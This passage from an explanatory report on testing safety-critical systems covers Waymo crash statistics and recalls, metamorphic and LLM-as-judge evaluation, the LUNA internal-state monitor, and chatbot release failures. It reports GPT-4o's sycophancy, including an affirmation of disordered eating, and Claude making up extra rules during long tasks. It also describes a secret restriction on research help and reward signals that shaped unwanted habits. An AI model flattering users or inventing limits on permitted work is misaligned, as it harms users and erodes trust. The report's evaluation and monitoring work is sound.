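| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
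| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row amounts to about 182 injury crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 1,023 expected from the benchmark. The corresponding numbers for the last row are about 3 and 58. Chance cannot explain differences this large, so the important question is whether the benchmark is fair.

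Waymo counts all its crashes, regardless of fault. It takes the human crash rates from police records in the same areas, restricts them to passenger vehicles on surface streets, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because a federal estimate found that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. The comparison does not adjust for time of day. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the benchmark reflects how people actually drive, which is a lower standard than careful driving.

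Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States avoided the correction for unreported crashes. They read the federal reports on driverless-car crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. This rate was 68% below that of human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The judgements are subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage, but a different method gave nearly the same result for injuries.

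Results for single cities are less stable. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. The figures differ partly because they cover different types of crash and different periods. Area probably matters too, because the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's is weighted towards the parts of the city where its cars drive.

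Empty taxis also lower Waymo's injury figures, because nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in its car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

Waymo's safety benefit is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where another driver can hit a Waymo from behind. Injury crashes of this type were 48% below the benchmark, compared with 96% for collisions at intersections. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved an injury or a deployed airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

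One crash in that review shows how a counting rule can leave out a failure. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV hit a pickup truck while trying to get round the Waymo, and the pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it includes only those in which its own vehicle was hit. The rule is reasonable, because police records of human crashes also leave out untouched vehicles, but it favours a driver whose typical mistake is to stop in a bad place.

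### A record spread over many versions

Kalra and Paddock's formula treats the fleet as one driver who never changes, but Waymo keeps updating its software. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for many years, argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

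Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and replaces its software every four weeks, so that each version covers 16 million miles. Even if a version had no deaths, the upper bound on its fatality rate would be about 19 per 100 million miles, 17 times the national human rate. Injury crashes are a better guide. One version would have about 11 of them at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 60 at the human rate, so a version that had lost all of Waymo's advantage over human drivers would stand out within weeks, but only after people had been hurt.

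Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its driving system. It says that dividing them would weaken the statistics, and that studies of older technologies such as automatic emergency braking pool different manufacturers' systems. Pooling is a sound way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far. Applying the result to next month's software also requires simulation and regression tests to show that the update made nothing important worse.

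### Closed lanes, twice

In 2026 Waymo repaired a fault that later returned. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo stopped its freeway service and recalled 3,871 vehicles. A recall of this kind usually means a software update. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) gives 16 June as the start of the update, and freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

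On 5 November, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the incidents followed corrective action for similar ones in May. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities.

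The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. The first concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

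The second recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo stopped at an intersection on an officer's instruction. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and it moved forward and was involved in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software to address this fault on 6 November.

Waymo responded to the freeway ban by saying that the construction-zone encounters on US 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the state to resume service and would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The company also maintains that its cars greatly reduce injury crashes compared with human drivers.

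Both statements can be true, but neither addresses the regulator's objection, which was about the danger to construction workers. Although no one was injured in the eleven entries into closed lanes, the chance of injury could still be as high as 24% per entry at 95% confidence, since 0.76¹¹ is about 5%. Even that limit is optimistic, because it assumes the entries were independent. Three cars entered the same closure on 5 November, and seven did something similar on one day in May. When every car runs the same software, one unfamiliar arrangement of cones can mislead all the cars that meet it.

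The crash record could not have ruled out this fault, because it omits cases where a car enters a closure without crashing, and the comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. A regression test would have been more relevant, but it can repeat only the closures that engineers know about, and the next closure may have different cones, lighting and lane markings.

It was also unclear whether a software update had fixed how Waymo's cars responded to school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove off while its lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining occurred after Waymo had reported that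 the update was deployed.

### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Four documents guide the argument for a self-driving car, and each deals with a different part of the problem:

| Document | Subject | A question it raises about closed lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, including software faults | What does the car do if the front camera fails beside the cones? |
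| ISO 21448 | Performance that is inadequate although nothing has malfunctioned | What if the camera works but the network does not recognise the closure? |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Did the training data include closures at night? |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous product | Does the evidence support the claim that the cars stay out? |

ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four and was written with human drivers in mind. Engineers following it rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could control it. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi cannot take over when a system fails, the way a driver often can.

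The behaviour described in the May recall seems to fall under ISO 21448, because the cars could enter the closed lanes without any part failing. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. It aims to find the unknown hazardous scenarios and make the known ones safe. Road driving and simulation both help find unknown scenarios, but nobody can count how many remain undiscovered.

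ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including on choosing training data and monitoring after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, lists the subjects that a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment of the argument. It sets no required mileage or pass mark.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adopts the principle behind ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which is to avoid unreasonable risk. Waymo now checks every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. In the safety case, Waymo explains why meeting those criteria should be enough and gives the test results. It uses the crash record afterwards to check the process, and says the record alone does not establish that the cars are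 "safe enough". Teoh and colleagues likewise caution that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not make a service safe.

For freeway closures, part of such an argument might run as follows:

1. Claim: the taxi does not drive in closed freeway lanes.
2. Argument: it recognises a closure early enough to avoid it, and if it enters one by mistake, it leaves safely.
3. Evidence: it did both in simulation, on a closed course and on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.
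4. Assumption: those tests resembled the closures that the taxis will meet.

The autumn incidents directly contradict the claim, whatever the earlier tests found. The tests may have left out the relevant closures, the simulator may have made them too easy to recognise, or a later update may have undone the repair, and each of these needs a different remedy. Until the developers know which one applies, the safest course is to remove freeways from the operational design domain, as the suspension has done for driverless rides. The California DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road before it lifts the ban.

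## Testing a language model when there is no answer key

A taxi that drives into a closed lane has plainly failed, but a language model's answer is often harder to judge. For example, if a model is asked why the sky is blue, two sentences suited to a child and a page about the scattering of light could both be good answers.

An exact comparison with one stored answer therefore won't work, and comparing meanings helps only somewhat. To compare meanings, a second neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning, and the test passes if the two lists are close enough. But "The capital of Chile is Santiago" and "The capital of Chile is Valparaíso" differ in only one word, so a threshold loose enough to accept correct answers with different wording may also accept the wrong city. Both methods also require someone to write the stored answers.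 Testers can avoid that by checking the model's answers to related questions against each other, having another model judge the answers, or examining the tested model's internal states.

### Asking a related question

Metamorphic relations work for text much as they do for sines and photographs. These are four common ones:

| Relation | Original question | Changed question | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
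| Paraphrase | What is the capital of Chile? | Which city is Chile's capital? | Same answer |
| Reordering | Is Santiago or Lima the capital of Chile? | Is Lima or Santiago the capital of Chile? | Same answer |
| Negation | Is Santiago the capital of Chile? | Is it false that Santiago is the capital of Chile? | Opposite answer |
| Entity swap | What is the capital of Chile? | What is the capital of Peru? | Different answer |

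*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, an early and influential version of metamorphic testing for language. It combines simple questions that have known answers with two kinds of metamorphic test. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional test makes a change that should move the output a certain way. Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test commercial services that rate how positive a text is. Replacing one place name with another changed Google's rating in 20.8% of cases. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" made Google's rating noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. These figures describe products from 2019, but the types of test are still in use.

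If a model answers "Santiago" when asked for the capital of Chile and "Valparaíso" when the question is paraphrased, at least one answer is wrong, so the tester can report a fault without knowing the correct answer. Another relation is that a typing error should not change the answer. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), software that applied this relation automatically turned "capital" into "apitpul". If a model replies that it doesn't know what the apitpul of Chile is, it has broken the relation, but the reported fault is a false alarm because the change destroyed the meaning of the question.

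Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which are all old models now. On average, 18% of the tests broke their relation. The researchers checked more than 900 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from none to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software.

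The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the question too much or too little. Other false alarms arose when the software compared answers by similarity of meaning, because it sometimes treated "unknown" and a longer admission of ignorance as different answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) acknowledges that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the test oracle.

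A relation can also suit one task and not another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". A system that outputs only "positive", "neutral" or "negative" should give both sentences the same label, but one that outputs a score from 0 to 100 would be right to score the second sentence higher.

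Rerunning a test doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues repeated the failing tests until each had run ten times. Of the real faults, 21% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a badly changed question. These false alarms probably recur because every run uses the same flawed question.

The data sets that Cho and colleagues used did have answer keys, so they could also count the errors that the metamorphic tests missed:

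| Original answer | Relation held | Relation broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers (10 out of 37). For example, a model that answers "Valparaíso" to both versions of the Chile question passes. The 11% in the top right corner includes errors that the answer key alone would have missed, because the model got the original question right and the changed one wrong.

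### Rewriting by the rules of logic

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent changes of meaning by altering a logical formula instead of a sentence. Each question gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The program applies a law of logic to the formula behind a premise, and a language model translates the result back into English. "All birds can fly" might become "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The two sentences are equivalent, so the answer must stay the same.

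The test covered six models and 3,091 such pairs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers to 20.8% of the pairs, GPT-5.2 to 26.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner, the worst of the six, to 29.4%. GPT-5.2 answered 73% of the original questions correctly, but got both versions right in only 57% of pairs. Reordering or repeating premises caused the fewest inconsistencies, 16% on average. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused 33%, which suggests that the models relied on what the words meant as well as on the logical structure.

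Zhou and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, or five in a sample of 360 violations. However, GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged, so the rate excludes any false alarms among the other 306.

Some inconsistencies may also be unrelated to the rewriting, because models can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which the researchers used where they could. Asking the unchanged question twice would show how much of the inconsistency is ordinary variation. Some of the rewritten questions are also ones nobody would ask. One conclusion reads "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". A model should handle this logically sound conclusion, but failing on it is weak evidence of how the model will treat customers.

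The tests again missed consistent errors. In the default setting, the models answered both versions wrongly in 14% to 22% of pairs without breaking the relation. Metamorphic tests can find suspicious answers with little effort, but the share of tests passed is therefore not an accuracy score.

### A second model as judge

A language model can also read an answer and decide whether it is good. The tester usually gives this judge a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer must do. Take a shop whose policy is to accept opened headphones only if they are faulty, and only within 30 days. A customer asks the shop's chatbot whether opened headphones can go back. The judge receives the question, the chatbot's answer, the policy and three criteria:

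1. The answer says that opened headphones must be faulty.
2. It gives the 30-day limit.
3. It doesn't promise a refund before anyone has inspected them.

The judge replies yes or no to each criterion, and ordinary software passes the answer if all three are met. Narrow questions like these are easier to answer consistently than "Is this a good reply?" But like any specification, the rubric has gaps. An answer that meets all three criteria but includes an invented 10-euro return fee would pass.

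When nobody can write a useful rubric, the judge can compare two answers. It receives the question and both answers, without the names of the models that wrote them, and picks the better one. This works for comparing two versions of a product, but the winner may still be unacceptable.

Testers check a judge by having people label some of the same answers. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading. If the judge and a person each approve 80% of answers at random, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

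κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Agreement between model judges and humans varies widely by task. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a Claude Opus 4.8 judge sorted 720 answers into three categories and agreed with the human label 98.8% of the time, for a kappa of 0.978. One author supplied all the human labels without seeing the judge's, but knew what the researchers hoped to show. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) covers a much harder task, assessing suggestions for improving a user interface. GPT-5.4 was too generous, and its kappa against the majority of human judges was 0.40. Adding a sentence that asked for conservative judgements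 raised it to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Human experts reached only 0.72 among themselves, so part of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

### What sways a judge

Researchers have documented three biases in language-model judges that compare answers. Position bias is a preference for the answer in a particular position, verbosity bias for the longer answer, and family bias for answers from the judge's own family of models. A tester can reduce position bias by running each comparison twice with the order swapped. Verbosity and family bias are harder to remove. A longer answer, for example, may be better.

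*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to correct a judge's confidence using human preferences. The judge outputs its confidence that the first answer is better, and a separate program learns where that confidence is wrong. If the judge is 80% confident in the longer answer in a group of cases where people prefer it only 65% of the time, the program lowers the confidence to 65%. It does this for many overlapping groups, including some that nobody has named.

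With an open 30-billion-parameter model as the judge, the method reduced the measured position, verbosity and family biases by about 64%, 60% and 46% (medians over several data sets). Agreement with people rose from about 63% to 69% on a large collection of safety-related questions and to 68% on a large collection of votes by chatbot users, where picking at random would give about 50%. The two collections hold about 74,000 and 54,000 human comparisons, far more than most product teams could collect, and the gains were generally largest on large collections. The corrected judge also reflects the preferences of the people who supplied the comparisons, even if they favour confident answers over accurate ones.

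Human labels can be contaminated as well. *Poli-Bias* (2026) adjusted its judge's instructions on 20 pairs of responses and measured agreement on 179 others, which is good practice. But the people who labelled the pairs had seen an earlier judge's verdicts. The paper warns that this inflates agreement for any judge resembling the earlier one, so it includes a separate blind study.

### Correcting the score

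Even a judge with no preference for length or position can give the wrong overall score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, in terms of two measures that doctors also use for medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects.

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% grades 1,000 chatbot answers, 600 of them good, it accepts 540 of the good answers and 120 of the 400 bad ones. It therefore reports a score of 66% instead of 60%. If a new version of the chatbot gave 900 good answers, the judge would report 84%, an improvement of 18 points when the true improvement is 30.

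If the tester knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first version, this gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60. In practice, the tester has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers, the 95% interval for the first version runs from about 52% to 68%, however many more answers the judge scores. If people had instead labelled 200 of the chatbot's answers chosen at random, the interval would be about 53% to 67% without a judge, so the judge saves no work for this purpose.

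Lee and colleagues calculated that a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected estimate can beat human labels alone. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of user votes between pairs of answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A judge that falls short of this threshold can still be useful for picking out individual bad answers, or for a quick check after every software change.

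Comparing two models is riskier, because the judge may make different errors on each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark the answers of two small models to biology questions. The questions had an answer key, so he knew the true result: Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points better than Qwen 2.5. These were the estimates of its lead:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 |
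| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A different correction, with human labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges picked the wrong winner, and the standard correction made the error worse. The judges were especially bad at spotting wrong answers from Gemma 3, but they still scored it too low overall. Family bias can't explain this, since one of the judges was a Gemma model. The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend remains valid when the share of good answers changes, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same, which they did not here. Fiedler advises measuring those rates separately for each model and reporting them with the result. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations still treat the judge's output as the truth or apply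 only rough corrections.

### Reading the internal states

Metamorphic tests and judges both work from the text alone. LUNA, the framework from Lei Ma's research group that maps a model's internal states, is meant to flag bad answers from what happens inside the network while it writes them. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *LUNA*. It has six steps:

1. Run the language model on many prompts and record its hidden state at each token. This is the long list of numbers that one of its layers passes on to the next.
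2. Compress each list to a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between states.
3. Divide the compressed space into regions. Each region is an abstract state, and an answer becomes a path from one to the next.
4. Count how often the paths move between each pair of regions and turn the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov model, in which the chance of each move depends only on the present region.
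5. Attach a measure of trust to the regions, such as how truthful the answers that pass through them tend to be.
6. Trace the path of a new answer and flag it if it looks abnormal.

A simplified example with invented numbers has three regions, A, B and C, with truthfulness scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Earlier answers in A stayed there 70% of the time, moved to B 25% of the time and moved to C 5% of the time. A new answer that follows the path A, A, B, B has an average score of 0.8. Another that follows A, C, C, C starts with the rare move from A to C and averages 0.375. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the second answer, perhaps before the model had finished writing it.

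Song, Xie and colleagues tested the framework on three open models and seven data sets. They used it to detect untruthful answers, inputs in an unfamiliar style (such as modern English rewritten to sound like Shakespeare) and adversarial attacks. For attacks, the area under the ROC curve reached 83%, which means the monitor would rate a random attack as more suspicious than a random ordinary input 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That was promising in 2023, but not good enough to rely on alone. Performance also depended strongly on which of the 180 settings they tried was used, and a user would have to choose the right settings in advance.

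LUNA still partly depends on an answer key, because someone has to judge which earlier answers were truthful before it can score the regions. A new kind of falsehood may also follow a path that looks normal. The Markov model is a crude approximation of a language model, which uses all the preceding text to choose each token. The method also needs the hidden states, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't use it.

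At the March 2026 seminar that Zheng and colleagues organised, Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida presented another method that follows an answer as it develops, by tracking the model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. The method treats confidence as a signal that changes over time, like the gap between two cars, and searches for signal temporal logic formulas that separate correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. One such formula might require confidence to recover within three steps of dropping. Ruchkin reported that the resulting confidence estimates matched actual correctness better than those from existing methods. The general patterns carried over between types of task, but the exact numbers in the formulas had to change from question to question.

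### Statistical claims and exact checks

At that seminar, Ma still presented LUNA as a proof of concept, and he called for statistical analysis of such models instead of yes-or-no guarantees. The chatbot's corrected score is a small example, putting the share of good answers to questions like these between 52% and 68%, at 95% confidence. Ma also argued that testing a model alone is not enough, because many products now add document retrieval, tools and several cooperating agents. A useful claim about an agent would also have to cover how often it succeeds when it repeats the same task.

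Some tasks still allow exact checks. If a model writes the parking-fee function, the tester can run it on 30 minutes and see whether it returns 0, however unusual the code looks. If a model solves an equation, a program can substitute the solution and check that the two sides match. Both tasks have many acceptable answers, but checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

Tevfik Bultan of the University of California, Santa Barbara, described a security tool at the seminar that uses this difference. A language model suggests an input that might exploit a weakness in a program, and conventional analysis tools test it by running the program. A successful attack shows that the weakness is real, without relying on the model's judgment. If the attack fails, the program may still be vulnerable to another input.

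Mathematical proofs allow the strongest check. When a model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can verify every step, so a proof that passes establishes the theorem for every case it covers. The remaining risk is that the formal theorem differs from the one the user intended. Someone who wants to prove a fact about all even numbers above 2 might get a valid proof about all even numbers above 20. Vijay Ganesh of the Georgia Institute of Technology presented work on translating ordinary mathematics into formal language, using a network trained to place statements with the same meaning close together. Comparing meanings is still difficult, but here it is only needed for the statement of the theorem, which is often short enough for a person to check.

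## Two chatbot releases that passed their tests

Chatbot developers have to judge whole versions as well as single answers. In under a year, OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Any of these updates could improve some answers and make others worse.

The usual protection is a regression set, a fixed collection of prompts that the team runs on both the old and new versions. Comparing average scores is not enough, because both versions can pass 800 of 1,000 prompts even if the new one fails 50 that the old one passed, and those 50 may all be about medication. The next step is a staged release, in which a small group of users gets the new version first. After the full release, the team monitors the live system and keeps the old version ready for a rollback.

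OpenAI and Anthropic both had procedures like this in 2025, and both released versions that their users soon complained about.

### The update that flattered people

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* gives an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

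The fault came from reinforcement learning, where OpenAI used several reward signals to rate the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

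The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | What it covered | What it showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testers | Long conversations with the model, judged by feel | Some disliked the change in tone, and some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing about flattery, which they did not measure |
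| Live comparison (A/B) test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' objection was vague, though, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well.

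None of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include that work. The live test could not make up for this omission, because if 55% of users prefer the flattering answer, a million more votes only increase confidence in the wrong conclusion. Users' ratings had also helped to train the model, so a test based partly on the same kind of rating was likely to favour it.

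By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

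OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the live test looks good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early and promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

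### Three faults in the software around Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the three faults the company eventually found. All three were in the software that runs the models, which had not been retrained.

| Fault | Models affected | When | Share of requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
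| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Wrong characters in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | Not published |
| Likely words dropped | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From late August; rolled back from 4 September | Not published |

The routing fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August caused many more requests to be misrouted. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many users because each user sends so many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least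 one misrouted. In practice the requests weren't independent, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. Some people therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on one type of processor. The software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error.

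The third fault involved how the software finds the most probable candidates for the next token and discards very unlikely ones before picking. In December 2024, engineers discovered that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to two steps that used different number formats and so could rank different tokens first. In August they corrected this and removed the workaround.

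But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, so a regression test that ran it once could easily have passed. Switching on a debugging tool could also change the outcome. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

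### Too small for the evaluations, too mixed for the users

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the models, and released changes to a small "canary" group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one bad line of code may correct it before finishing, so the task still passes.

Noise made the faults harder to detect. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its expected score falls to about 79.4%. But in a random sample of 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by 2.5 points in either direction. An evaluation that doesn't go through the live routing system would miss the routing fault no matter how many questions it contained.

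Users did notice, but their reports were hard to interpret. Chatbots always draw some complaints, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish the new ones from normal variation. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

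Anthropic's first public explanation was incomplete. In a notice that Willison quoted on 30 August, the company reported 56.5 hours of lower quality in Opus 4.1 and blamed a single software rollout. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that on 12 September it added Opus 3 to the affected models and, ten minutes later, announced that it had found the causes.

Anthropic's remedies were evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, continuous evaluation of the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which needs no answer key because a Thai word in a reply to English text about gardening is suspicious whatever the correct answer is.

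### The same complaint from different causes

Both models became worse for users, but the faults needed different tests and repairs. GPT-4o's learned behaviour had changed, so it would have flattered people on any correctly working server, and a suitable set of prompts could have exposed the problem before release. Claude's weights had not changed. The same model could answer well on one server and badly on another, so engineers had to test the installations customers were using.

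Rolling back worked for both releases, but a learned fault can outlast the version in which it first appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Its models had started to mention goblins in their metaphors, and use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. No evaluation flagged the increase. OpenAI eventually found that responses using an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

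A reward signal for that personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then it had already started training GPT-5.5 on examples that included many goblins, so it had to add an instruction to its programming tool to suppress them. A team that repairs a learned fault therefore also has to check the next model's training data.

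Users can also mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault. In June 2026 Anthropic secretly limited some of the help its new model, Claude Fable 5, gave with research on language models, to stop people using it to develop rival systems. It removed the limits after two days and admitted that it should have told users, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). The company attributed other complaints to excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful.

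### Did the remedies work?

Seven months after its first account, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which traces another month of complaints to three changes. This time the faults were in the products built around the models:

| Change | In use | How it got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
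| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned after an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted it again on every later turn, but only in sessions that had been idle |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing showed no drop; a broader set of evaluations later showed one of 3% |

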